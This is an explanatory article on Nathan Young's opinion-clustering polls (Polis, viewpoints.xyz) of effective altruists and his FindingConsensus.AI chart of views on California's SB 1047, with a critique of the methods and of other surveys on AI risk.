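# Nathan Young's viewpoints.xyz and the mapping of disagreement about AI risk

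## How Polis and viewpoints.xyz turn votes into a map of opinion

Nathan Young is a forecaster who builds online tools. He writes on Substack, on LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence) and on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Since 2022 he has run polls meant to show how opinion in these communities divides into groups and what the groups agree on. He first used the open-source tool Polis and then his own site, viewpoints.xyz.

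In both tools, people read short statements one at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. Polis totals the votes, as a conventional poll would, but also compares each person's votes with everyone else's and sorts the voters into opinion clusters, whose members vote more like each other than like the rest. It then identifies the statements that every cluster tends to accept.

Young's starting point is that online discussion gives a poor idea of what a community thinks. In *Polis (Cluster) Poll*, Young (2022) warned EA Forum readers against treating the loudest voices as representative of everyone. He also says that when he ran polls on Facebook, the people who wrote answers were overwhelmingly men, but the gender balance was much more even when he offered options to vote on. He guesses that a certain argumentative kind of person, usually a man, enjoys writing long replies, so people like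 that dominate polls that accept only written replies.

This evidence is thin. Young gave no counts and said he did not know whether the pattern held on the EA Forum. It is easier to accept the more general point that fewer people reply when replying takes more work, and that there is little reason to expect those who do to be typical. In Young's experience, the people who put in the most effort are not the best informed.

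Young also defends anonymity because it might have brought out more support for the rights of women, gay people and animals, which for most of history were unpopular to speak up for. He adds that it makes it easier to push back against powerful people. One EA Forum user objected that writers learn nothing from a silent vote. Several readers had voted to disagree with this user's argument that theft from an individual is wrong even if many people benefit, but none had explained which step they rejected. Young agreed that reasons would be nice to have, but replied that those readers had already chosen not to comment and he was glad of any information at all. His reply makes sense for readers who would otherwise have stayed silent, but is less convincing if some would have commented had there been no easy button to press.

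### From votes to clusters

Polis dates from 2012. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where a civic technology group used it to run consultations on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who developed Polis, describe the whole procedure in *Polis* (2021).

An organiser posts a prompt and usually a few seed statements, so that the first respondents have something to vote on. Respondents vote on the statements they are shown for as long as they like, and can write new ones for others to vote on. A moderator either approves each new statement before others see it or removes bad ones afterwards.

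The order is random but weighted. Each statement gets a priority of

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

where the two probabilities are estimates from the votes so far, N is the number of votes on the statement, and E is its "extremity", which is high for statements that help to tell voters apart. The last factor exists to give new statements a chance. It equals 9 when a statement has no votes, falls to 2 after fifteen votes and then approaches 1. Because of the squaring, a brand-new statement has about twenty times the weight of an otherwise identical one with fifteen votes. A statement that nobody supports sinks towards zero and rarely comes up again.

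The votes go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the table has many gaps. Polis fills each gap with the average vote in that column. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a threshold that Small and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

Each row gives a person's position in a space with one dimension per statement. Young's 2022 poll had 185 statements, which is too many dimensions to draw. Polis reduces these to two with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. It finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. These two directions become the axes of a map on which people who voted alike appear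 near each other.

The map's axes are unlabelled and, as the University of Melbourne's *The Polis visualisation* explains, do not stand for any particular statement. Readers can interpret left and right only by checking which statements divide participants. One respondent to Young's 2022 poll reported not understanding the graph at all.

Someone who voted on few statements has a row made mostly of filled-in averages, which places them near the middle of the map whatever their opinions. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by the square root of C/Cp, where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that the person voted on. A respondent who voted on 25 of 100 statements moves to twice their original distance from the centre. Small and colleagues concede that this can overcorrect early on, because the weighted order tends to put the most divisive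 statements first.

The last step groups people into clusters with a method called k-means. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. The method needs a value of K in advance, so Polis runs it for every K from 2 to 5 and keeps the one with the best silhouette coefficient. The Computational Democracy Project's documentation page *K-means* describes this coefficient as a measure of how well the clustering explains the data. To keep the number of clusters from changing back and forth as votes arrive, Polis adopts a new K only after it has scored best four times in a row.

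K starts at 2, so Polis always reports at least two clusters, even for a crowd with no real division. It finds clusters on the flat map instead of in the full table, so a disagreement that the two axes leave out cannot produce a cluster. The number of clusters can also change during voting. In Young's 2022 poll, it moved between two and three.

Young's respondents were self-selected, so he told readers not to use the poll to claim that some percentage of EAs held a view. He argued that it could still show that a cluster exists and which opinions go together within it, even if respondents weren't representative. This is mostly right, but the poll can't identify clusters among people who didn't take part, and the map's axes also depend on who responded.

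### Scoring agreement across clusters

Once Polis has grouped voters into clusters, it can rank statements by their support among people who usually disagree, rather than by total support. This general idea is called bridging. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has yet given it a fully rigorous definition, though several platforms already compute some version of it.

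The Polis version is group-informed consensus. For each cluster, take the number of people who agreed with the statement, add 1, and divide by the number who voted on it plus 2. Then multiply the results for all the clusters together:

score = product over clusters of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the cluster would agree. The added 1 and 2 start the estimate at one half before a cluster has voted, and they keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

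Suppose a poll has a cluster of 80 people and a cluster of 20, and everyone votes on every statement. In the large cluster, 76 people agree with statement X and 56 with statement Y. In the small cluster, 2 agree with X and 14 with Y. X has more total support, 78% to 70%, but Y has the higher bridging score. X scores 77/82 × 3/22, or about 0.13, and Y scores 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47.

The formula is meant to produce that reversal. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents it as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. Even one small cluster united in opposition can keep a statement's score low when everyone else supports it. Polis can still use X, because it also lists the statements that set each cluster apart. It picks them in part by dividing the estimated chance that a member agrees with a statement by the same chance for everyone outside the cluster.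 For the large cluster that ratio is about 6.9 on X and 1.0 on Y, so X distinguishes the cluster well, while Y doesn't distinguish it because outsiders are about as likely to agree.

Blair and colleagues show that the formula can score a statement higher even when its support is less even across clusters. Suppose 50 members of the large cluster and all 20 of the small one agree with a statement Z. Z has the same total support as Y, spread much less evenly, yet it scores higher. Remesh, another deliberation platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any cluster instead of the product, and Y scores higher on that measure.

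| Statement | Agree in large cluster (of 80) | Agree in small cluster (of 20) | Total support | Polis score | Lowest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 76 | 2 | 78% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Z | 50 | 20 | 70% | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The reason is that, apart from the added 1s and 2s, multiplying the rates amounts to counting pairs of supporters from different clusters. Y has 56 × 14 = 784 such pairs and Z has 50 × 20 = 1,000. Whether Z bridges the divide better than Y depends on what one means by "bridging". Everyone in the minority supports Z, but three in eight of the majority do not.

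The score also depends heavily on where the cluster boundaries fall, according to the Polis documentation, and it changes with the number of clusters. A statement with 70% support in every cluster scores about 0.49 when there are two large clusters and about 0.17 when there are five, so scores aren't comparable between polls, or within one poll before and after the number of clusters changes.

Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division of the voters, since a population can split along several lines. They propose using every statement as a dividing line. To score a statement X, they separate the people who approve of some other statement from those who don't, and measure how well X does on both sides. They repeat this for every other statement and average the results. In one version, X's score rises with how much pairs of people who both approve of X disagree across the whole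 poll. They tested their measures on data from French presidential elections and from Polis, and found them much more robust to missing votes than the Polis method, which is a serious advantage in polls where most people answer only some of the questions.

### What viewpoints.xyz does differently

Young's own site uses the same kind of voting. Young (2023), in *EA Strategy Fortnight Surfacing Poll (89 responses so far)*, introduced an early version as an anonymous poll in which respondents could see how others agreed and disagreed with them. They could add points of view for others to vote on, as in Polis, and he invited them to edit statements for clarity. A separate analytics page showed the results, at first with little detail. One reader asked how to see the number of votes, and another pointed out that knowing 30% agreed was little help when the other 70% might have disagreed or skipped.

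By around March 2024, when Young posted *Community norms poll (2 mins)* on LessWrong, votes were still anonymous, but each respondent had a string of letters and numbers that tied their votes together. Each person's votes could therefore form a row in the same kind of table that Polis starts from. Without the string, the site would hold only a total for each statement.

There is no sign that viewpoints.xyz itself ever clustered the votes it collected. Neither the 2023 post nor the 2024 one mentions clusters. Later in 2024, an EA Forum user guessed that opinion on a controversy about Manifest, a forecasting conference, would fall into at least four sizable clusters and probably five to seven. Young replied that about a hundred people had taken his viewpoints.xyz poll on the subject, and that anyone could download the anonymous data from the results page and run k-means to find the clusters.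 He probably wouldn't have suggested this if the results page already showed them, so the site seems to have left clustering to its readers.

Without clusters there is also no group-informed consensus. In *Nathan Young's Shortform*, Young picked out points "with a lot of agreement" after the norms poll, but a measure of overall agreement ranks X above Y. To find statements like Y, a reader would have to take the data and make all the choices Polis makes automatically: how to fill in missing votes, which voters to drop and how many clusters to look for. Two careful readers could get different clusters from the same data. The measures Blair and colleagues propose would suit this data better because they need only the table of votes.

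In exchange, viewpoints.xyz was easy to use. Its later home page, Viewpoints' *Create and Share AI-Powered Polls for Instant Audience Insights*, describes a much easier process. The creator names a topic and an audience, an AI model drafts the poll, and the creator edits and approves the questions before sharing them by link or QR code. Polls are private by default, and results appear as people respond. The page is aimed at meetings, events and classrooms, as well as communities and researchers. It advertises "consensus building" but doesn't mention clusters or a bridging score.

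There is also no mention of respondents adding statements. If they can't, that is a bigger departure from Polis than the missing map. Small and colleagues consider it a defining feature of Polis that participants set the dimensions of the conversation, because only disagreements covered by the statements can show up in the votes. If the AI model and the poll's creator both overlook the question that divides a group, no analysis of the answers will recover it.

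## The polls Young ran on the effective altruism community

The fullest published results of Young's method come from his polls of effective altruists, a community very concerned about AI risk. Most of the questions are about how the movement should run itself, whom it should listen to and whom it should invite to its events, and the percentages Young wrote out are for those questions, not for any about AI. The polls relate to AI indirectly, because in several of them one cluster stands out for its concern with existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), and many effective altruists see AI as a leading source of that risk.

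### The FTX poll

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. It went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Eight days later, Young opened a Polis poll on EA, governance and FTX. About 220 people voted, more than in any of his earlier Polis polls.

At one point Polis showed three clusters in the poll about FTX. According to Young, the first thought the matter was overrated and wanted clear suggestions. The second wanted stronger internal safeguards and held EA responsible for not spotting the problem. The third resembled the first, but its members were more likely to hold those views and also thought that flirting at EA conferences should be fine after the day's programme had ended. Respondents could add statements about whatever was on their minds, so a statement unrelated to FTX helped define the third cluster.

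By the next morning there were two clusters of roughly equal size. Robert Jones, an EA Forum user, described one as longtermist, meaning its members give great moral weight to the distant future. They also considered EA humble about what it knows, didn't think EAs should blame themselves for FTX, and were unenthusiastic about making the movement more democratic. The other cluster took the opposite positions. Another user, who had written some of the statements, said the grouping matched a division he saw among EAs offline.

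Jones was less happy with the report that Polis generated. Young had told readers not to quote percentages of EAs, but the report opened with a list of statements on which 60% of respondents had agreed or disagreed. Jones thought readers could easily mistake these for consensus positions, even though the 220 volunteers might not be typical and 60% "isn't much of a consensus".

Young's defence is that an unrepresentative sample can still show that a cluster exists. That does not support the 60% list or the claim that the two clusters are roughly equal in size, because both are purely claims about shares.

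Estimating the size of each camp requires a different kind of survey. Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, of the research group Rethink Priorities, surveyed the community in December 2023 and January 2024. According to the podcast The Nonlinear Library, 46% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they wanted EA to change more than it already had because of FTX, while 26% disagreed. The survey came a year after Young's polls, and its question differed from the one that separated his clusters, but the result is a reason to doubt that the movement was evenly split.

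Jones also thought the statements Polis highlighted represented the clusters poorly. One was by someone who didn't believe in longtermism and felt unable to tell other EAs so, when the more basic "I think longtermism is true" was available. This is probably partly because Polis favours statements with a high ratio of agreement inside a cluster to agreement outside it. Suppose 40% of one cluster and 4% of the other agree with the longer statement, while 90% and 30% agree with the basic one. The ratio is 10 for the longer statement and only 3 for the basic one, although the basic one separates the clusters by more (60 percentage points, compared with 36).

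The longer statement also makes two claims at once, so a vote against it could be a vote against either. Passes were just as hard to interpret. One user counted about five things a pass could mean, including having no opinion, finding it too early to say and finding the statement too ambiguous. Another had passed on almost everything, often because the wording was ambiguous. Young replied that expressing uncertainty was good and "a feature here". That is fair for people who are unsure, but Polis records every pass as 0, so even a larger or more representative sample wouldn't distinguish them from people who dislike the wording.

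### The poll on "EA aligned"

Another of Young's Polis polls began with a tweet by someone who disliked hearing EAs call people or projects "EA aligned". Most respondents thought the phrase was useful. Most also wanted EA to welcome people with different personalities and ways of presenting themselves, and had not felt dismissed for "not being EA enough".

This time Polis found four clusters. People in the first called themselves EAs, cared about existential risk and didn't worry about belonging. People in the second and third disliked the phrase, but only those in the third worked in EA fields. They had also heard others described as "not aligned". People in the fourth worried about not being enough of an insider and found EA a bit like a cult, although they were often involved in EA social life.

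Separating the people who disliked the phrase by whether they work in the field is more informative than counting them together, because those who work in it may be reacting to how colleagues use the phrase, and the others to how it sounds from outside. Young concluded that the phrase itself mattered less than some people's sense that they weren't "EA enough".

One reader was frustrated that Polis treated a statement he fully endorsed the same as one he only leaned towards, and suggested a scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Someone replied that the bigger problem was that Polis was too hard to use. Young wanted forums to build in polls like this one so that users could always see the clusters in each other's beliefs. The EA Forum added polls in April 2025, but they were much more limited than what he had proposed. EA Forum's *Polls* describes them as simple voting tools that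 users embed in posts.

### The listening exercise

In December 2022 Young tried to use polling to reach decisions. *What specific changes should we as a community make* (Young, 2022) set out four steps. He would collect popular suggestions, run a Polis poll on them, research those with consensus across the community or within a cluster, and then poll again. He expected the whole process to take each participant about half an hour, spread out to leave time for thought.

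For the first step, people posted suggestions of one or two sentences as Forum comments and voted on each other's. The top suggestion, which scored 93, was to recognise that the core EA community doesn't suit everyone and to support other ways of doing good. Inviting critics and outsiders to speak at EA conferences scored 85. Another suggestion, which scored 84, was that Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, should become less visible as its public face. These scores are rough, partly because Young's voting instructions were nearly the reverse of the Forum's usual ones, and one user realised that all his votes were backwards.

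Stephen Clare, another user, found most of the suggestions too vague to be useful. He wanted specific proposals, such as letting guest grantmakers decide 20% of a particular fund's grants, rather than "EA should democratise". Others defended general statements as a reasonable first step.

The Polis poll followed a day later, and in a second post under the same title Young described two clusters of respondents. Group A cared more about existential risk and feared that scrutiny might lead decision-makers to make worse choices. Group B wanted more transparency and more critics at conferences, and disliked EA's work with people under 18. In Group B, 55% said they felt exhausted at the thought of more community engagement and 44% thought their careers had suffered. Young took these figures as a reason to run a representative poll, and they don't support a stronger conclusion.

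Group A looks a lot like the longtermist cluster from the FTX poll, and Group B like its opponents. This similarity is better evidence of a real division than either poll alone, because Polis always reports at least two clusters, but nothing in its method would make clusters from different statements similar. The two polls were only seventeen days apart, though, and many of the same people probably answered both.

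The results also support Clare's complaint about vagueness. Nobody had yet disagreed with the statement that the core community doesn't suit everyone, which Young himself called "a bit vague". Almost everyone wanted critics at conferences, and most respondents wanted more critical voices on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. But when the poll named particular critics, no group of names had the support of more than half of Group A. Even in Group B, few people wanted the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. Young suggested that it is hard to find critics "you like who are really gonna be critical". A bridging score would have ranked the general statement very highly without showing that respondents agreed much less about particular speakers.

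Young kept the poll manageable by removing some of the statements that people added. He explained that his FTX poll had collected far too many statements and that he wanted ones with consensus. One participant accepted this in principle but said that some core issues were now missing. Removing statements can hide a division among the participants themselves, which an unrepresentative sample does not do.

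Young then postponed the exercise, saying that it was too soon "given what we don't know". In January he tried a simpler method in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list* (Young, 2023), where he asked people to post reforms for others to vote up or down. One user compared two of the results. A proposal that EA institutions "select for diversity" in hiring had an agreement score of −21, while one that EA organisations aim to be "less politically and demographically homogenous" had +27. The user thought the wording of the first had set off a reaction against anything that sounded "woke". Another replied that the first implied sometimes passing over the better candidate, while the second left the method open. Either way, neither score represents the community's view on diversity. The wording of any one statement affects clusters less, because they depend on people's answers to many statements.

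### Three polls on viewpoints.xyz

The first of Young's community polls on his own site, in June 2023, was about EA strategy and had 89 responses when he titled the post. Young followed up on three statements that drew uncertain answers: that grantmakers should not sit on the boards of organisations they fund, that the FTX crisis had greatly affected how outsiders saw EA, and that the recent treatment of personal giving was frustrating. He asked people to explain what they meant and added that, from what he had heard, funders outside EA often do sit on such boards. This is a sensible use of a small poll, because explanations from a few uncertain respondents are useful even if the poll doesn't show how common their uncertainty is.

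Young ran *Community norms poll (2 mins)* on LessWrong around March 2024, after a long dispute about Nonlinear, an organisation whose former employees had accused it of mistreating them. The poll asked what norms the community should have in future. Many people skipped statements or said they didn't know, so Young invited readers to add clearer ones. One reader objected to the statement that the risks Nonlinear took "were not worth it". He could imagine accepting even greater risks if someone had calculated them, and thought the real problem was carelessness. If he agreed with the statement, his vote would look the same as that of someone who wanted less risk, and a clustering program would count the two votes as agreement.

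The third poll was about the Manifest conference, run by people from the prediction-market company Manifold. In June 2024, critics accused the conference of featuring racist speakers. Young posted his poll in the comments on *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024), a post by one of the organisers, and on an attendee's critical account. He asked people to vote only once but said he couldn't enforce it. Repeat voting usually makes a group look bigger than it is, but with only about a hundred respondents, ten identical ballots from one person could look like a small, separate cluster.

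Less than four hours later, Young posted early results. He saw a lot of agreement. People disagreed most about whether Manifold had done enough and whether EA should separate from the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. They were most confused about the conference's finances and aims, and what it had been like.

One user said the results had already changed and that Young should have waited at least a day. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, agreed, citing how different people's views were in London and San Francisco. If the Forum's timestamps are in UTC, the poll's first hours fell in the afternoon in San Francisco but in the late evening and night in London. The timing could have affected the clusters as well as the shares, since a group that was mostly asleep might not have shown up at all. Young said he had meant to keep updating the results, and by 23 June the poll had 112 respondents.

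The Forum user who had expected opinion on Manifest to form at least four clusters made a longer criticism. He thought that short statements with only agree, disagree and an ambiguous skip would tend to reveal two big camps and miss the groups within them. He wanted five-point scales and follow-up questions. For example, people who thought Manifest had done wrong could say how much each factor mattered to them and which new facts would change their minds. He also pointed out that an early poll can miss cruxes nobody has found yet, while a late one comes after much of the discussion has happened.

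Young replied that he felt he could never please people on the Forum and that the poll was "significantly better than no poll". The critic agreed, and said only that the data didn't suit the questions he wanted to answer. Another commenter said their reaction to perhaps 50 or 60% of the questions was "it depends", and suggested that avoiding this would take costly interviews or much more careful drafting.

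Young could have made a stronger case on the number of clusters. Ten agree-or-disagree statements allow 1,024 sets of answers, even without skips, and the poll on "EA aligned" produced four clusters from such votes. Whether smaller groups show up depends more on whether someone has written statements that divide them than on the voting format. The objections about "it depends" and about missing cruxes are harder to answer. They don't show that the two camps are unreal, but they leave open why people are in them and what would change their minds.

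Young (2024) then started a discussion with *Truth-seeking vs Influence-seeking*, in which he combined the poll's results with popular Forum comments and proposed that EAs disagreed about how far to put truth ahead of influence. In one of the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the power dynamics around AI would become so complicated that EA's best contribution would be to seek the truth. Users had voted 42 to 22 in favour of the comment.

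In the top reply, Lukas Gloor rejected the label "influence-seeking". He said he valued considerateness, and he thought that putting truth-seeking above everything else drove considerate people away. Young answered that he thought the real motive was to avoid being associated with certain people or ideas. Gloor said this wasn't true of him at all. The votes couldn't distinguish the two motives, because people who care about EA's reputation and people who want a kinder community might both object to the same speaker. A further poll could have asked about each motive separately to see whether the same people held both.

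## Mapping disagreement about AI: FindingConsensus.AI and cluster surveys

Young does not appear to have published results from any viewpoints.xyz poll about AI risk. His most detailed work on disagreement about AI is FindingConsensus.AI, a website that charts how public figures and organisations would answer specific questions. Young and his team estimated the answers from public statements, so the site did not depend on those figures and organisations voting (Young, 2024, *A new process for mapping discussions*).

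Civic Tech Field Guide's *Finding Consensus* lists Young and Robert Gordon as the founders of FindingConsensus.AI. An organisation that Young did not name had paid for most of the work because it wanted such a tool for another project. When that project didn't go ahead, Young reused some of the work to chart opinion on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

### Four disagreements about one bill

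According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), SB 1047 would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, send the attorney general a statement of compliance and report safety incidents. It would also have protected whistleblowers. Yoshua Bengio (2024), a pioneer of modern AI, called the bill "positive and reasonable". The venture capital firm a16z warned in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2024), that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment.

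Young wanted to know why some people loved the bill and others hated it. He found that they disagreed about whether it would reduce large risks from AI, hamstring the AI industry, cover many AI models, or in effect ban open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Knowing these reasons is more useful than counting supporters and opponents. An opponent who thinks the bill would do nothing about large risks is unlikely to accept a less burdensome version, but one who thinks it would reduce those risks and is just too burdensome might.

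Young looked most closely at how many companies the bill would cover by 2029. Some people seemed confident that it would cover no more than ten. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University, thought it would almost certainly cover more. He pointed out that the bill wasn't just about language models, and that nobody knew how its training-cost threshold would work in practice.

Among other conditions, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train. If a company spends $70 million on the final training run and $50 million on the experiments leading up to it, the model exceeds the threshold only if regulators count the experiments too. Two people could therefore expect the same spending and still give different answers.

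Young suggested asking people whether they expected a narrow or a broad definition of training costs. That would have been a good next step, but it would not have shown that coverage was a crux. Coverage is a crux only if someone would change their overall view of the bill after learning that it covered, say, five companies rather than fifty, and Young quotes nobody who said they would. He also switches between counting companies and counting models, which could give very different numbers because one company can train several models.

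Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, the day before Young's post appeared on the EA Forum. The question will never resolve because there will be no covered companies to count in 2029. Forecasters could still ask how many companies will have spent $100 million on training a model by then, but they would first have to decide what counts as a training cost, the same difficulty Ball had with the bill.

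In his veto message, quoted in Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Governor Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards even to the basic functions of large systems. Young's four disagreements don't include whether to regulate AI by size or by use, so someone could have understood all four and still not have expected Newsom's objection.

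### Estimating what people think

Young defended guessing, arguing that it can be hard to find a quote that answers a specific question even when someone's opinion is fairly clear. For example, a16z had said that the bill would damage the industry and might drive companies out of San Francisco, so Young thought it reasonable to show the firm as almost certain that the bill would hamstring the industry.

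Young was tempted to estimate the views of organisations with no relevant quotes. Organisations can currently benefit from being vague about specifics, even while campaigning for or against a bill, and a default estimate would have made vagueness less attractive. He decided against it because readers wouldn't expect entirely guessed positions and he wanted the site to seem legitimate.

As safeguards, he tried to make clear that the answers were estimates, and he let people contact him to correct theirs. He thought it would be a journalist's error to repeat an estimate without saying it was one, but he still worried about it.

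These safeguards deal with individual mistakes but don't help much with a bias that affects the whole chart. If the team infers someone's answers partly from their general attitude to the bill, supporters will seem to agree with each other on every question whether or not they do, and so will opponents. Even a16z's letter leaves room for such inference, because a law can "stifle" open-source AI without effectively banning it.

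The coalition behind SB 1047 shows how such guesses could be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post by a supporter, describes Economic Security Project Action as a progressive nonprofit that wanted people to share broadly in AI's benefits. The group came up with the idea of a public computing cluster, which was included in the same bill as the safety rules. Its support for the bill is therefore little evidence that it expected the rules to reduce large risks. Charts of estimated answers can show what positions exist but are poor evidence of which opinions go together.

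On the EA Forum, Chris Leong suggested letting public figures opt out of the site. Young asked whether they should also be able to opt out of "being written about in articles". This is a good reply where the site quotes people, but less convincing where it estimates their answers, because articles normally report what a person said. Another user, Gabe K, suggested having a language model sort statements by topic and use sentiment analysis to classify each person's stance, with someone on the team approving the results. That would save time, but sentiment analysis mainly detects whether someone sounds positive or negative, so it could make supporters and opponents look even more uniform.

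Young has also made a spreadsheet of expert opinions on AI, with percentages he inferred from those opinions. He expected some people to disagree with his numbers and asked for criticism. He has to judge both what an expert believes and what number fits that belief. Two experts might both say "serious risk" when one means 5% and the other means 50%.

### The hope of saving progress, and how readers responded

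Young compared discussions of AI to *50 First Dates*, a film in which a man courts a woman who forgets him every day. People repeat the same arguments and forget any progress they made. He wanted discussions to have something like the checkpoints in a video game. Participants would record what they had settled, make sure everyone knew it, and start from there next time. Eventually they could concentrate on their remaining disagreements and look for deals by saying that they opposed one version of a proposal but would support another.

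Young gave the bill as his example of how this could work. Lawmakers had raised the threshold for covered models, clarified the open-source rules and removed a planned government body, while keeping liability for the most powerful models. He guessed that these changes had won the bill powerful endorsements and made it more likely to pass. They are evidence that opponents' objections can lead to a compromise, but lawmakers reached this one through ordinary redrafting, so we can't learn much from it about whether a chart would have helped.

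Young wrote of the site, "I don't think it's clearly valuable yet", adding that it didn't get thousands of visits a day. One journalist had called this kind of site useful as a source of quotes. Young softly supported the bill. He thought some of its opponents were arguing in bad faith, but after doing the work he found it much easier to empathise with others. This new empathy may be the best evidence that the exercise was worthwhile, but Young had read the statements and tried to work out what each person meant. Someone who only looks at the finished chart might not gain the same understanding.

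One LessWrong reader thought the project had been a good use of Young's time but learned nothing from its content. The reader was not surprised that a16z and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed the bill, or that people in AI safety supported it. They thought a newcomer who cared about safety would simply have concluded that the bill was good because safety people liked it. Polls of scientists had once changed the reader's mind about nuclear power, but they considered Young's samples much smaller and less representative.

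A reader who already knew that LeCun opposed the bill could still, in principle, have learned from the site how many companies he expected it to cover. But that required the team to have found a specific statement like Ball's, because an answer inferred from LeCun's general opposition would have added nothing new.

Another LessWrong user, espedair street, thought the details of SB 1047 distracted from the mapping idea and suggested separate posts about the site and the technique. Young was later disappointed that the post had received far less karma (the forum's voting score) than one he had written about dealing with journalists. A reader told him that the mapping post, unlike the one about journalists, hadn't quickly made clear how it would be useful.

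### Surveys that asked people directly

Other researchers have asked people about AI directly. Niclas Kupper ran a Polis poll on LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and published *Poll Results on AGI*. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts why they were or weren't worried. Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, in *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, used a newer version of Polis to survey a much broader group. In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled people interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports the results.

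| Survey | Who took part | What they answered | Form of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poll Results on AGI* | 74 volunteers | 55 statements: agree, disagree or pass | Two clusters of people |
| Field | 111 AI experts, about 10% of those emailed | Nine statements on a five-point scale | Two sets of related beliefs |
| Kroner Dale and colleagues | Over 1,000 Americans, recruited to match demographic quotas | About 1,150 statements, mostly written by participants | Clusters of 773 and 273 people |
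| CaML | 14 invited researchers and volunteers on the EA Forum | 14 statements for researchers and 15 for volunteers, on an 11-point scale | Average and spread for each statement |

Kupper's poll ran for about a month around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Polis placed 70 of the voters in two clusters. In the more worried cluster, 90% thought AGI was more likely than not before 2040, and 79% put the chance of an AI takeover above 15%. Voters in the other cluster expected AGI to take longer, and 60% of them disagreed that the chance of a takeover was above 15%. In the more worried cluster, 90% also thought an AI scientist of roughly human ability could improve itself to superhuman levels, compared with 33% in the other.

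For a while there was also a third cluster, which expected AGI soon but didn't think it would be very dangerous. New votes can change the number of clusters, so its members may not have changed their minds when it disappeared. The final map made early AGI and dangerous AGI look like parts of one position, but some voters had accepted one without the other. Knowing that people can hold these views separately is more useful today than the forecasts, which came from a few dozen volunteers four years ago.

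Field also reports two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool, so future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for control and self-preservation, so researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field chose the nine statements by using the language model Claude to extract common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts, then rewording the most frequent ones.

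These clusters group beliefs, though, rather than people. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 means one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Such links can appear even when opinion is spread evenly between two extremes and few people hold either worldview in full.

Many respondents seem to have mixed the two views. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which belongs to the agent view, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, which belongs to the tool view. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are compatible, since someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it.

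Field suggests some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 15% of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already think the risk is serious are also more likely to read about it. The safety researchers' answers differ strikingly from those of academics and industry staff, but their average scores are all consistent with a group of just seven people. Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship, so their answers are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general think.

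Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, three warning about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed participants' views. Field takes this as evidence that the worldviews are robust, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. With so few, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

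The American survey is much better evidence of public opinion than a poll of forum volunteers would be. Kroner Dale and colleagues recruited participants to match the population on characteristics including gender, region and income, though the sample had slightly too many Democrats and too few people aged 18 to 24. People in the larger cluster were very interested in regulating AI. The smaller cluster included more Republicans, and its members were a bit more worried about government overreach and more optimistic about AI's potential.

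Even here, the cluster sizes call for caution. Participants cast 87,317 votes, about 77 each, so a typical person voted on only about 7% of the statements, compared with about half in Kupper's poll. If the new version of Polis fills gaps with averages, as the original does, more than nine-tenths of the table used to form the American clusters consisted of averages rather than votes. The cluster sizes therefore don't establish that three-quarters of Americans belong to a pro-regulation camp, especially as both clusters agreed that AI must be regulated to prevent misuse and protect privacy.

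That shared statement doesn't specify any rules, penalties or companies. The fight over SB 1047 was largely about such details, so someone who accepts the statement could have taken either side. The clusters also agreed that social media should clearly label posts made by AI, a more specific policy that gives lawmakers more guidance.

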